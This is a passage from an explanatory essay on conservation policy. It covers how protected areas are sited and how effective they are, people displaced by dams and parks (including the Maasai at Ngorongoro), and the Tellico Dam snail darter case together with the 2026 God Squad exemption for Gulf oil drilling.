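The result for cropland could be due to chance, but the others are unlikely to be. Strict reserves and national parks were on even higher, steeper and more remote land than areas with looser rules, so governments gave the strictest protection to the land under least threat.

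The pattern doesn't prove that governments chose land because it was cheap. A government that cared only about scenery would choose many of the same places, because mountains are beautiful as well as expensive to farm. Baldi and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by ranking factors by how much each helped a statistical model predict where strict reserves are. Isolation scored 34.6 and low population 19.9, compared with 12.7 for attractiveness to tourists. However, they measured attractiveness by the number of photographs posted online per local resident. That number is high wherever few people live, and it rises when a new park draws visitors, so the ranking can't fully separate the effect of scenery from that of cheap land.

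There are exceptions within countries. Joppa and Pfaff note that US wildlife refuges, which the government chose mainly for breeding birds, tend to be on lower and more fertile land. These refuges have to be where the birds breed, and a marsh in farming country is often the only suitable place.

More recent reserves have followed the older pattern. Venter and colleagues (2018) compared protected areas created before 2004 with those created over the next ten years, and found that both groups were sited to avoid good farmland rather than to protect threatened species. The new areas brought 85 threatened vertebrate species under protection for the first time, but Venter and colleagues calculated that better-chosen sites could have covered more than 2,500 for the same cost.

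### What a reserve changes

Location matters because a reserve saves only the forest that someone would otherwise have cleared. Suppose a reserve on steep, remote land loses 2 per cent of its forest in 20 years, while unprotected forest that is just as steep and remote loses 5 per cent. Protection has then saved about 3 per cent of the reserve's forest. If the rest of the country lost 20 per cent, comparing the reserve with it would overstate the saving at 18 per cent, because most of that difference comes from the steep slopes and lack of roads.

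Andam, Ferraro and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring the effectiveness of protected-area networks in reducing deforestation*, compared protected land in Costa Rica with similar unprotected land, a method called matching. They estimated that without protection, people would have cleared about 10 per cent of the protected forest between 1960 and 1997. Conventional methods overstated this effect by more than 65 per cent, which implies a figure above 16 per cent.

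Researchers can only match land on features they can measure, so protected land might still differ from its match in some hidden way, such as having an owner who never meant to clear it. Andam and colleagues tested how much such differences could matter, and their conclusion held. They also found that the parks had shifted very little clearing into nearby forest.

Studies of other countries have found effects of different sizes:

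- In Colombia, protected forest shrank by 1.54 per cent over 15 years and matched forest by 2.61 per cent, according to *Effects of spatial autocorrelation and sampling design*.
- In Southeast Asia, protected areas lost about a third as much forest cover as similar unprotected land between 2000 and 2018, according to *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover*.
- In Indonesia, protection saved 1.1 per cent of forest on average between 2000 and 2012, according to *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation*. Results for single parks ranged from 5.3 per cent saved to 3.4 per cent more loss than expected.

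Some of the effects look small because the studies cover only a few years. *Emerging Evidence* also reports that Costa Rica's protected areas saved about 1 per cent of forest between 2000 and 2005, or roughly 0.2 per cent a year. That is not far below the yearly average for the earlier period, based on Andam and colleagues' figure of 10 per cent.

Matching lowered the estimated effect of reserves in Indonesia, Malaysia and Myanmar but raised it in Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia. It can raise the estimate if a government protects land that is under more pressure than average.

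Global studies agree that protection usually reduces forest loss, though by less than a simple comparison of protected and unprotected land suggests. *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes* reports that when Joppa and Pfaff compared protected land with similar unprotected land in 147 countries, the apparent effect of protection shrank in 80 per cent of them. Protection still reduced the conversion of natural land in 75 per cent of the countries. Wolf and colleagues (2021) examined more than 18,000 protected areas and found that protection had cut the deforestation rate by 41 per cent. They calculated that protecting 15.7 per cent of the world's forest therefore had the same effect as fully protecting 6.5 per cent.

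Geldmann and colleagues (2019) reached a gloomier conclusion from 12,315 protected areas in 152 countries. They tracked population, night lights and farmland over 15 years, rather than trees. On average, these pressures grew at least as fast inside protected areas as on matched land outside. In the tropics, farmland spread faster inside. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that Geldmann's team included grassland and other open country, which people can plough without clearing forest. Neither study measured poaching, which can empty a forest of animals without any loss of trees.

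Reserves prevent more clearing where people want the land. In the Brazilian Amazon, reserves near cities and roads prevented more deforestation than remote ones. Suppose a government can afford to protect either 10,000 hectares of remote forest, where people would otherwise clear 1 per cent, or 500 hectares beside a road, where they would clear 40 per cent. The remote reserve saves 100 hectares and the roadside one saves 200, but the remote reserve counts for 20 times as much towards the 30 per cent target. A target based on area therefore gives governments a reason to protect land that was already fairly safe.

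Remote reserves may still be useful later. If a road reaches one of these forests in 30 years, a government will find it much easier to defend an existing park than to create one after ranchers have arrived. A study that ends before the road is built won't measure this benefit.

### Parks that governments shrank or abolished

That benefit depends on the park's legal protection still being in force when somebody wants the land. Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, counted 3,749 cases in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018 in which governments shrank a protected area, weakened its rules or abolished it. They removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection and loosened the rules on a further 1.66 million.

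Protected areas now cover about 24 million square kilometres of land. The area that lost all protection is equal to about 2 per cent of that, and the area with weaker rules to about 7 per cent. Most land that governments have reserved is still reserved, though no buyer has yet come forward for much of it.

About 62 per cent of the cases involved large-scale development such as mining, oil, dams or industrial farming, as Runte's argument would predict. Of the changes governments made, 78 per cent came after 2000. This may partly reflect better records, and by then there were also many more protected areas to weaken.

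A US president can create a national monument without Congress, and monuments have also been easy to change. In 1915 President Wilson shrank Mount Olympus National Monument, an area of valuable timber in Washington State, by about half. In 2017 President Trump cut Bears Ears in Utah by about 85 per cent, and President Biden restored it in 2021. In April 2025 Trump opened much of a marine monument in the Pacific to commercial fishing, but a federal judge ruled that August that the fisheries agency could not simply drop its existing rules.

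Counts of protected areas can hide such changes. *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* updated Ethiopia's entries in the international database by adding 12 new areas and removing 12 that the government had abolished. The total hardly changed, but the areas on the list protected different animals.

A park can also fail while its legal status stays the same. Almost a third of the world's protected areas are under intense pressure from farms, buildings, roads and people, according to *What is Threatening Forests in Protected Areas?*.

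### What protection costs

Guarding a park takes rangers, vehicles and fuel every year. Waldron and colleagues (2020) estimated that the world was spending about $24 billion a year on protected areas. They put the cost of expanding these areas to 30 per cent of land and sea and managing them properly at $103 billion to $178 billion a year, so spending covered about a seventh to a quarter of the need. In 2026, Together for the Ocean gave a similar range for the need, $100 billion to $180 billion.

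Poorer countries contain much of the habitat and have the least money to protect it. Developed countries promised at least $20 billion a year for nature in developing countries by 2025, but missed the target. International funding for the 30 per cent goal alone is $4 billion a year too low, according to a report described by HAC for Nature and People, a group of governments that supports the goal.

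Governments and other donors announced nearly $2 billion in new funding at Yerevan, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity* quotes an estimate that about $2.4 trillion a year goes to subsidies that can harm nature. Subsidies for crops or cattle make clearing land more profitable, which also makes nearby parks more expensive to defend.

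### When governments set land aside

A government is more likely to create a reserve when it gives up little by doing so and influential people value the place. Suppose voters value a mountain valley at $5 a hectare each year, grazing there would earn $2 and rangers would cost $1. Protecting the valley produces a net gain of $2 a hectare. If voters valued a lowland forest at $50 a hectare but crops there would earn $100, the government would probably let farmers clear it. A new opportunity to mine the valley can also reverse the decision to protect it, even if voters value the valley as much as before.

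Voters can take into account benefits that a landholder could never charge for. They will sometimes pay a high price for them, as they did for Redwood National Park, although few forests have as many admirers as those with the tallest trees in the world.

Somebody also has to enforce the decision to protect a place. The high seas, which belong to no country, make up more than 60 per cent of the ocean's surface, but protected areas cover only 1.66 per cent of them, according to IUCN. The first treaty designed to protect wildlife there came into force in January 2026, but it still relies on governments to control their own ships.

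Yellowstone was poorly protected in its early years. Congress gave the park no money until 1878, and its first superintendent worked without pay. Poachers killed animals freely, and in 1886 the army took over. Soldiers could expel poachers but had no legal power to punish them. In March 1894 they caught Edgar Howell, who had been killing some of the last wild bison in the country. A magazine published the story, and within two months Congress made killing animals in the park a crime.

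By 1902 only about two dozen bison were left in Yellowstone. They had survived in a high, snowy valley that was much poorer habitat than the plains their species had lost. The park now has several thousand.

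## People displaced by dams and by parks

Governments have moved tens of millions of people to make way for reservoirs and parks, even though people can protest, go to court and sometimes prove that they own the land. The last wild bison in Yellowstone had no such say in whether Congress protected them.

### Villages under reservoirs

A government that builds a dam wants a valley to store water in. It would flood the same valley if nobody lived there, and the project would cost less, so the displacement is incidental even though officials know they have to move people out.

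The main estimate comes from *Dams and Development* (2000), the report of the World Commission on Dams, an independent body that included both builders and opponents of dams. The Commission concluded that large dams had physically displaced 40 to 80 million people, including 26 to 58 million in China and India. The range is wide because the sources disagree so much. Estimates for India alone run from 16 to 38 million.

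Planners have also tended to count too few people. In 1979 a tribunal expected the Sardar Sarovar dam in western India to displace 6,147 families. By 2000 the state governments had raised the estimate to 41,000 families, or about 205,000 people, which still excluded at least 157,000 people displaced by the canals. At the Pak Mun dam in Thailand, officials counted 241 displaced families when construction began in 1991. By March 2000, after long protests, the government had compensated 6,204 households for lost fishing.

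The figure of 40 to 80 million also excludes people who kept their homes but lost their fish or the floods that watered their fields. A study led by Brian Richter of The Nature Conservancy put their number in the hundreds of millions (Minard 2010, *Dams Cutting Off 400 Million People From Food and Income*).

Protest could be dangerous. Eight Tonga people died when the authorities shot at villagers resisting removal for the Kariba dam in southern Africa. At the Bargi dam in India, the authorities filled the reservoir without warning and flooded 162 villages.

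### How resettlement makes people poorer

Michael Cernea (1996), in *Eight Main Risks*, described what people stand to lose when a project displaces them. Cernea was a sociologist at the World Bank, which lends governments money for dams. His eight risks are:

- losing land;
- losing work;
- losing a home;
- sliding down the social scale;
- going hungry;
- falling ill or dying;
- losing shared resources such as forests and pasture;
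- losing the neighbours and relatives who used to help.

Paying cash for land compensates for only the first of these, and often not fully. Suppose a family earns $600 a year from its own field and $400 from a forest and river that the whole village uses. The government pays the market price of the field and nothing for the forest and river. If hundreds of displaced families then look for land at the same time and the price of land rises by a quarter, the money buys a field that yields only $480 a year. The family has lost more than half its income, although it received the official value of everything it legally owned.

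Cernea wanted planners to use the list before a project began so they could prevent these losses, but many did not. The World Commission on Dams reported that at least 46 per cent of the 10 million Chinese people resettled for reservoirs were still in extreme poverty. At Indonesia's Kedung Ombo dam, a 1993 study found that 72 per cent of the 32,000 displaced people were worse off.

### Who gained and lost from India's dams

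Case studies may draw attention to the worst dams. *Dams* (Duflo and Pande, 2007) therefore estimates the effects of irrigation dams across India. Simply comparing districts with and without dams would be misleading because governments may build dams where farming already has better prospects.

Duflo and Pande used the slope of rivers to address this problem. Irrigation dams work best on gently sloping rivers, because water won't flow through canals on flat land and erodes them on steep land. Slope therefore helps predict where dams were built. If, after accounting for other differences between districts, slope affects changes in poverty only through dams, then changes in poverty that follow the predicted pattern of dams are an effect of the dams. Economists call this the instrumental variables method.

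| Effect of dams | District with the dam | Districts downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Farm output | No clear change | Higher |
| Losses when rain fails | Larger | Smaller |
| Rural poverty rate, per dam | Up 0.77 points | Down 0.15 points |

Between 1973 and 1999, the average district gained five dams of its own and ten upstream. On these estimates, its own dams raised its poverty rate by 3.85 percentage points (5 × 0.77) and the upstream dams lowered it by 1.5 points (10 × 0.15), for a net increase of 2.35 points. Overall, the rate fell by 23 points over the same period.

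The evidence that dams increase poverty nearby is weaker than the evidence that they benefit farmers downstream. When Duflo and Pande allowed for districts suited to dams already following different trends, the estimated increase in poverty near dams fell to 0.25 points and could have been zero. Palmer-Jones (2022), in *What should we say of Dams who mainly ‘metrics’ mastered*, also argued that their data on river slopes contained errors and that counting dams treats huge and tiny ones alike. With new data, he found no clear harm to farming in the dams' own districts, but gains downstream where the land suited irrigation. He did not retest the effect on poverty.

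A district average can also hide a lot of hardship. The average Indian district had 1.5 million people, while a typical dam displaced 13,000, according to a World Bank study. If all of them became destitute, the district's poverty rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

Those who gained from the dams could have helped to compensate those who lost, through charges for irrigation water. But India's charges were often too low even to maintain the canals.

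People seem to have done better where they could organise. The increase in poverty was about half as large in districts where British rulers had not put landlords in charge of collecting land tax. Earlier research had found that people in those districts were better at acting together to obtain public services. Duflo and Pande suggest these people were also better at demanding compensation, but had no data on the payments.

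### Rules on payment and consent

India's Land Acquisition Act of 1894 let the government take land for a public purpose in return for cash. People without formal title typically received nothing. Similarly, the authorities at Thailand's Kao Laem dam refused to resettle the Karen, an ethnic minority who made up a fifth of the displaced people, because they had no legal residence permits.

Owning land didn't guarantee prompt payment either. When the Grand Coulee dam flooded reservation land in Washington State in 1940, the US government burned houses belonging to the Colville tribes before paying for them, though it had already paid white owners across the river. The tribes received cash in 1941, but Congress didn't approve compensation for their share of the dam's earnings until 1994, when it granted them $53 million and a yearly payment.

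India replaced the 1894 law in 2013. The new law raises payments for rural land and offers help to some families who own no land. It also requires the consent of 80 per cent of affected families for private projects and 70 per cent for public-private partnerships, but it requires no consent for a dam that the government builds for itself.

In 1980 the World Bank adopted a resettlement policy that Cernea helped to write. Under its current standards, which date from 2018, borrowers must pay the full cost of replacing what people lose and restore their livelihoods. People with no legal claim to their land still qualify for help and for payment for their houses and crops.

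The Bank has often failed to make borrowers follow such rules. It helped fund Kedung Ombo while the 1980 policy was in force. According to figures the World Commission on Dams cites, the Bank's projects displaced 47 per cent more people than its staff had expected when assessing them. In 2015 the Bank acknowledged serious failings in how it tracked resettlement, and a group of investigative journalists calculated that its projects had deprived about 3.4 million people of homes, land or income over a decade.

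A lender's rules matter only while the borrower wants the loan. The World Bank began funding India's Sardar Sarovar dam in 1985. An independent review in 1992 found that the resettlement broke the Bank's rules, and the Bank demanded improvements. India gave up the rest of the loan in 1993 and finished the dam with its own money.

The standard for Indigenous peoples is more demanding. It requires free, prior and informed consent, meaning that a community agrees without pressure, before the decision, and knowing what the project will do. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration that rules out relocating Indigenous peoples without such consent. The declaration isn't a treaty, so governments can endorse it without making consent a condition of their projects.

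There is some evidence that negotiating helps. The World Commission on Dams found fewer injustices where displaced people had negotiated their compensation. In Uganda, meetings with local councils led the builders of the Mubuku III hydropower project to reroute canals and displace fewer people. After a long struggle at Brazil's Itá dam, residents won a resettlement programme they managed themselves, though the Commission also lists Itá among projects with delays of 5 to 15 years. Negotiation may seem more effective than it is if companies mostly agree to it where few people have to move.

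### Emptying the first national parks

Some of the people displaced by the Sardar Sarovar dam project had to leave to make room for a wildlife sanctuary rather than a reservoir. When governments clear residents from a park, they do so deliberately. A park authority that does this is much like the farmer who shoots crop-raiding elephants, because it wants nothing from the people except that they leave.

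In *Dispossessing the Wilderness* (1999), the historian Mark Spence argued that Americans had to remove Native people from the early national parks before they could admire the land as untouched wilderness. Shoshone, Bannock and Crow people had long hunted or lived in the Yellowstone country. The park's early superintendents wanted them gone, partly for fear that reports of Indians would frighten tourists.

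An 1868 treaty let the Bannock hunt on unoccupied federal land. In 1896 the Supreme Court ruled that this right had ended when Wyoming became a state. The Court rejected that reasoning in 2019, in a case about a Crow hunter.

Yosemite's Native residents stayed longer. A militia drove the Ahwahneechee out of the valley in 1851, during the gold rush, but many came back. They worked in the hotels and sold baskets to tourists, and the park tolerated them while visitors enjoyed having them there. Being useful protected them for a time, as it had protected horses before motor vehicles. Later the National Park Service let only its employees and their families stay, and it demolished homes as people left. The last Native village was gone by 1969.

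### Do wild places need to be empty?

Conservationists have serious reasons for limiting settlement. People hunt and clear land, and their livestock compete with wild animals for grass. Domestic animals can also spread disease. In 1994 canine distemper, which probably came from village dogs, killed about a third of the lions in the Serengeti.

Forests often survive well when the people who live in them are in charge. Sze and colleagues (2022) found about a fifth less deforestation on Indigenous lands across the tropics than on similar unprotected land. Legal title may help. Baragwanath and Bayi (2020) found less clearing in Indigenous territories in the Brazilian Amazon, but only after the government had fully recognised the community's ownership. Blackman and colleagues (2017) found that titles in the Peruvian Amazon cut clearing by more than three-quarters, though they measured this only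 in the year a community received its title and the year after.

However, BenYishay and colleagues (2017) found that formally recognizing territories in Brazil had no effect on deforestation, perhaps because many of the territories they studied were under little pressure. Satellite images also don't show hunting under the trees. Still, the evidence as a whole makes it hard to argue that a forest must be empty of people to survive.

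### The Maasai at Ngorongoro

Tanzania tried to let people and wildlife share the same land. The authorities first moved the Maasai, cattle herders who once grazed the Serengeti, to Ngorongoro and Loliondo in 1959, according to a letter published by the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2023). The Maasai had a promise that they could stay in Ngorongoro in return for giving up the Serengeti. Eight UN experts quoted in allAfrica's *Tanzania* date that promise to 1951 and want the government to honour it.

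The government now argues that too many people live in Ngorongoro. The area had about 8,000 residents in 1960 and could have 276,651 by 2050, according to Mbashiru's *Ngorongoro relocation flaws exposed as Samia vows action*. Officials fear that people and livestock will damage habitat, block wildlife routes and reduce income from tourism.

Some researchers have found local overgrazing, while others point to the effects of tourism. *Maasai Group Rejects Tanzania’s Ngorongoro Reports, Deepening Rift Over Land Rights* (Byemelwa, 2026) reports that they can't settle how much each matters without a shared, open set of data. The government plans to increase tourist accommodation in the area from 1,555 beds to more than 2,590, according to Bénin Web TV's *un comité de l’ONU demande l’arrêt des expulsions de Massaï à Ngorongoro*. The extra beds make it harder to believe that conservation is the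 only motive, though they don't disprove the ecological argument.

Since 2021 the Tanzanian government has offered families in Ngorongoro houses and land at Msomera, about 600 kilometres away. By March 2026, 1,678 of roughly 23,000 households had moved. Makoye's *Maasai displacement fears grow as Tanzania moves to reshape Ngorongoro* describes an elderly man who received a three-bedroom house for an extended family of 18 and left after a few nights.

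Tanzania's government calls the relocation programme voluntary, but a commission appointed by President Samia Suluhu Hassan found that it had relied on persuasion rather than genuine choice. The Maasai International Solidarity Alliance says that restrictions on health care, schooling and grazing have forced families out.

That commission and a second one, on land use, submitted their reports in March 2026. Neither report had been published when the campaign group Survival International described them in an account reproduced in Dissident Voice's *Commissions Call for Mass Eviction of Indigenous Maasai from World-famous Tourist Destinations* (2026). According to that account, the commissions want to continue relocation and end the Maasai's recognised right to live in Ngorongoro.

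In August 2026 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination told Tanzania to stop forced evictions immediately. It called for adequate housing, compensation and access to remedies where eviction was unavoidable, according to JURIST's *UN committee sounds alarm as Maasai in Tanzania face evictions and abuse* (2026). The committee can't enforce its demands. In an earlier letter, it cited letters it had sent in 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2016.

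Tanzania also disputes who counts as Indigenous, which affects whether the Maasai can insist that their consent be sought. In November 2026, a government representative told a UN review that the country has more than 120 ethnic groups and that hunter-gatherers such as the Hadzabe were its earliest inhabitants, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania Reiterates On Land and Ethnic Rights At UN* (2026).

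### What voice and title added

Speaking up made governments count people they had overlooked. Thailand paid for lost fishing at Pak Mun because families kept protesting, whereas the fish and birds harmed by a dam can't dispute official figures. Refusing to move can also slow a relocation. More than nine in ten households were still in Ngorongoro five years after the relocation programme began, though poor housing at Msomera may be part of the reason.

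When governments badly wanted a project, people who organised against it more often changed the terms on which they left than stopped it. Sardar Sarovar's opponents, for example, won better surveys and got the World Bank to demand changes, but they didn't prevent the dam.

Legal title to land mattered most in deciding who was compensated, but a government can still change the law, delay payment or ignore a court judgment. Title also doesn't help people who make their living from a river or forest they don't own.

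Even a clear victory in court may not end a dispute over displacement. The Ogiek, a people from Kenya's Mau Forest, won a case against their government at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in 2017. They were still fighting to stay in 2026, according to Mbenywe's *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting*.

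## The snail darter and the power to exempt projects from species law

In June 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam on the Little Tennessee River because it would have wiped out the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. Fifteen months later, Congress ordered the dam's completion anyway, and the river was dammed.

The case depended on section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which applies to anything a federal agency does, pays for or permits. According to the current text, in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*, the agency must make sure that the action is not likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. Section 7 does not cover a plantation company that needs no federal money or permit, but the Act's separate ban on harming protected animals does.

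A 1966 law required agencies to preserve the habitat of threatened species only as far as was practicable and consistent with the agencies' main purposes. Congress left these limits out of the Endangered Species Act of 1973, so under section 7 an agency could not justify destroying a species by showing that a dam would bring large economic benefits.

An agency whose project might harm a listed species consults the Fish and Wildlife Service, which handles most land and freshwater species, or the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), which handles most marine ones. The service then writes a biological opinion. If it expects the project to jeopardise a species, it looks for a "reasonable and prudent alternative", a way to achieve the project's purpose without jeopardising the species.

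Federal projects rarely conflict outright with species law. Most federal actions don't need a formal consultation, and most biological opinions either find no jeopardy or offer an alternative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

### A fish in the path of a dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, started building Tellico Dam in 1967. It wanted a lake that would attract development to its shores, provide recreation and help control floods. The dam would have no generators, but a canal would carry water to a nearby hydroelectric plant, which would produce enough extra electricity to heat 20,000 homes.

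The reservoir would cover about 16,500 acres, much of it productive farmland. TVA acquired more than twice that area because it planned to sell the land above the waterline for homes and industry. More than 300 families had to leave. Taking farms to resell them looks more like expropriation than flooding them does, even though TVA paid the owners. The valley also held the sites of Echota, the sacred capital of the Cherokee, and Tanasi, the town that gave Tennessee its name.

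Local people and conservation groups first sued over the dam's environmental review, which held up work for 21 months. During that delay, in 1973, the zoologist David Etnier discovered the snail darter, a small fish, in the river. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act about four months later. Opponents of the dam asked the Interior Department to list the fish as endangered, and it did so in October 1975. The snail darter lives in fast, shallow water and eats almost nothing but snails, which need clean gravel. The reservoir would have turned its only known habitat into a deep lake.

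TVA thought the only solution was to move the fish. It put some in the nearby Hiwassee River, but the Interior Department doubted that TVA had properly checked whether they could survive there.

Opponents sued again in 1976. The trial judge agreed that the dam would very probably jeopardise the species, but he let the work continue. The project was about 80 per cent complete, and he found that stopping it would waste $53 million. He also thought it would be absurd if someone could block a finished dam by discovering a rare fish the day before TVA filled the reservoir. An appeals court reversed his decision in January 1977, partly because the danger to a species may become clear only after construction is well under way.

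In *TVA v. Hill*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's ruling by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost" and had viewed the value of endangered species as "incalculable". Judges therefore had no authority to weigh the fish against the more than $100 million Congress had spent.

Congress had kept funding the dam after learning about the fish, and its appropriations committees had said that the Act should not stop the project. Burger wrote that a vote for TVA's budget did not repeal another law. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that the Act should not apply to a project so close to completion. He predicted that Congress would amend the Act.

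### The committee that refused

Congress changed the Act within five months. It created the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the God Squad, which can exempt a project even if a species dies out as a result. Six members are senior federal officials, including the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army. The president appoints one more member from each affected state.

An ordinary exemption needs at least five votes, and the members have to find that:

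- there is no reasonable and prudent alternative;
- the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species, and the project is in the public interest;
- the project is important to a region or the country;
- the agency and the applicant have not made commitments during consultation that rule out alternatives.

The last test prevents an agency from pouring concrete during a consultation and then arguing that it has spent too much to stop. If the committee grants an exemption, it must require measures to limit the damage, such as breeding animals in captivity or buying habitat.

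In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, mainly for economic reasons. Its staff estimated that completing the project would produce about $6.5 million a year in benefits and cost about $7.2 million, including the value of the land under the reservoir. The staff left out the money TVA had already spent because it could not be recovered. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the project was not worth finishing even though it was about 95 per cent complete.

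The estimate did not depend on assigning a monetary value to the snail darter, so even someone who cared nothing about the fish had reason not to flood the valley.

The committee has voted on only a few occasions:

| Year | Project | Species at risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused |
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Granted, with conditions |
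| 1992 | 44 federal timber sales, Oregon | Northern spotted owl | Granted for 13 sales |
| 2026 | Oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale and others | Granted on security grounds |

The 1992 exemption did not last. Environmental groups claimed that the White House had improperly pressed committee members for their votes, and an appeals court ordered an inquiry. The Clinton administration later dropped the exemption request.

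### How Congress completed Tellico

In June 1979 John Duncan, a congressman from Tennessee, added a clause to a spending bill that ordered TVA to finish the dam despite the Endangered Species Act or any other law. The House approved it in less than a minute, without anyone reading it aloud. House rules barred members from changing existing law through a spending bill, as Burger had noted a year earlier, but the House enforced that rule only if a member objected.

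Senator Howard Baker helped get the exemption through the Senate, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*. President Carter signed the bill that September.

Cherokee plaintiffs then sued to protect their sacred places and the graves of their ancestors. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the Cherokee did not own the land. In 1980 an appeals court held that not owning the land did not by itself defeat a religious freedom claim, but it still ruled against them because they had not shown that the valley was central to their religion. TVA had already evicted the last landowners and closed the dam's gates in November 1979. Some of the land it took is now a retirement community with golf courses.

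### What became of the snail darter

The dam destroyed the snail darter's habitat in the Little Tennessee, but the species survived. The fish that TVA had moved to the Hiwassee bred there, and from 1980 biologists found previously unknown populations elsewhere. The government reclassified the snail darter from endangered to threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in October 2022.

The snail darter may never have been a separate species. Ghezelayagh and colleagues (2025) compared its DNA and anatomy with those of related fish in *Current Biology* and concluded that it is an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which lives mainly in Arkansas and Missouri. The Interior Department had described the snail darter as genetically distinct when listing it.

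Zygmunt Plater, the law professor who argued the case against TVA in the Supreme Court, objected to the finding. Biologists disagree about how different two populations must be to count as separate species, and he thought the researchers were too ready to treat them as one. He also warned that doing so would make it easier to weaken the Act.

Even if the researchers are right, the darters in the Little Tennessee might still have qualified, because the 1973 Act allowed the government to protect subspecies and smaller interbreeding groups as well as full species. But it would have been harder to argue that closing the dam would cause an extinction if the same species also lived in Arkansas.

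### The Gulf exemption

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico. NMFS's most recent estimate, from 2022, was 51 whales, so a single death removes about 2 per cent of the species. A federal study found that the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill killed about 17 per cent of the species, according to Nilsen (2026) in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*.

In May 2025 NMFS concluded that oil and gas activity in the Gulf was likely to jeopardise the whale, because ships could hit and kill it. NMFS proposed an alternative under which companies could keep drilling if they took precautions, chiefly developing technology to prevent collisions. The companies were following these measures until the exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

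Environmental groups sued because they thought the opinion understated the danger, while Louisiana and the oil industry sued because they thought it overstated the danger. A court had thrown out the previous opinion in 2024 but delayed the effect of its ruling until NMFS could write a new one, so permission to drill never lapsed.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued that another such ruling could halt production. On 13 March 2026 he notified the interior secretary that national security required an exemption for the whole Gulf oil and gas programme. When the committee met on 31 March, he said lawsuits made it impossible for companies to plan new projects, and he pointed to the war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route.

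He relied on a clause that nobody had used before. Under the Act, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the defence secretary finds it necessary for reasons of national security. The Act doesn't define those reasons or specify what evidence he must give. Most committee members thought they had no power to refuse, and all six federal members voted for the exemption. No state representative took part.

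The committee's order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), states that the usual application and tests do not apply to a security exemption. The request would probably have failed those tests at once, because NMFS had identified an alternative.

In 1973 John Dingell, who managed the bill in the House, used a military example to explain how strict section 7 would be. The Air Force was practising bombing near the whooping crane's winter home in Texas, and Dingell told the House that the new law would require the defence secretary to remove the threat. The security clause now lets the defence secretary override the law.

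The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029. A lease can run for about 40 years, so some exempt drilling could continue into the 2060s. Accidentally killing a listed animal during this work no longer violates the Endangered Species Act.

It is less clear how much protection remains. The committee's order keeps the protective measures already in the oil programme, but does not appear to include the alternative that NMFS added to prevent collisions. Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026) argues that companies no longer have any legal duty under the Act to take such measures. The Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies to Rice's whale, and no committee can grant a blanket exemption from it.

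### Lawsuits over the exemption

Environmental groups argue that the committee can act only on a proper application, after a wildlife service has found that no alternative exists. They also dispute the security finding. The Center for Biological Diversity argues that the government could use the threat of litigation to justify an exemption for almost anything, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Asks Court to Reverse ‘God Squad’ Exemption for Gulf Oil* (2026). Other plaintiffs say that species reviews have never stopped drilling in the Gulf and that its oil output is at a record high, in a press release that Biz New Orleans published as *Louisiana Wildlife Federation Joins Lawsuit Against Endangered Species Committee* (2026).

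No court has yet ruled on these arguments. In June 2026 a federal judge in Maryland dismissed the challenge to the 2025 opinion because the exemption had made it irrelevant. In November the federal district court in Washington dismissed three lawsuits against the exemption. It held that only appeals courts can hear such cases, according to dpa-AFX's *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026).

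Environmental groups had also filed petitions in the appeals courts but withdrew them. At the start of December they still had time to appeal the November dismissals. The law firm Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the only challenge left in the appeals courts came from oil and gas interests. The Fifth Circuit, an appeals court in New Orleans, will hear it on 6 January 2027. The case is about whether the committee can require protective measures as a condition of an exemption, so a ruling for the companies could reduce the whales' protection.

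### Did the strict rule defeat itself?

As Powell's prediction suggests, one lesson from Tellico is that a rule that ignores cost will last only until it blocks something powerful people want. Congress created the exemption committee within months of the ruling and gave Tellico its own exemption in 1979. That year it also softened section 7, which had required agencies to ensure that their actions "do not jeopardize" a species. Agencies now have to ensure only that their actions are "not likely to" jeopardize one.

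But Congress kept the rest of the duty, and section 7 has applied to federal projects for more than 50 years. The committee granted only two exemptions before 2026. The rule has probably lasted because agencies can nearly always comply without giving up their projects. Tellico was unusual because the agency could not fill the reservoir without losing the river.

Plater and other opponents of the dam conclude instead that the law exposed a bad investment, and the evidence supports them on the economics. Without the fish, TVA would probably have finished the dam in the mid-1970s, and no panel of senior officials would have compared the remaining costs with the benefits. The delay also gave the transplanted fish several years to establish themselves before the dam's gates closed.

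Exposing the dam's poor economics did not stop it. The committee's findings were public when Congress voted, but they were not binding. Taxpayers across the country paid most of the construction cost, while Tennessee would receive the lake and any jobs that came with it. Tennessee's representatives therefore had good reason to want the dam even if it was a poor investment for the country as a whole.

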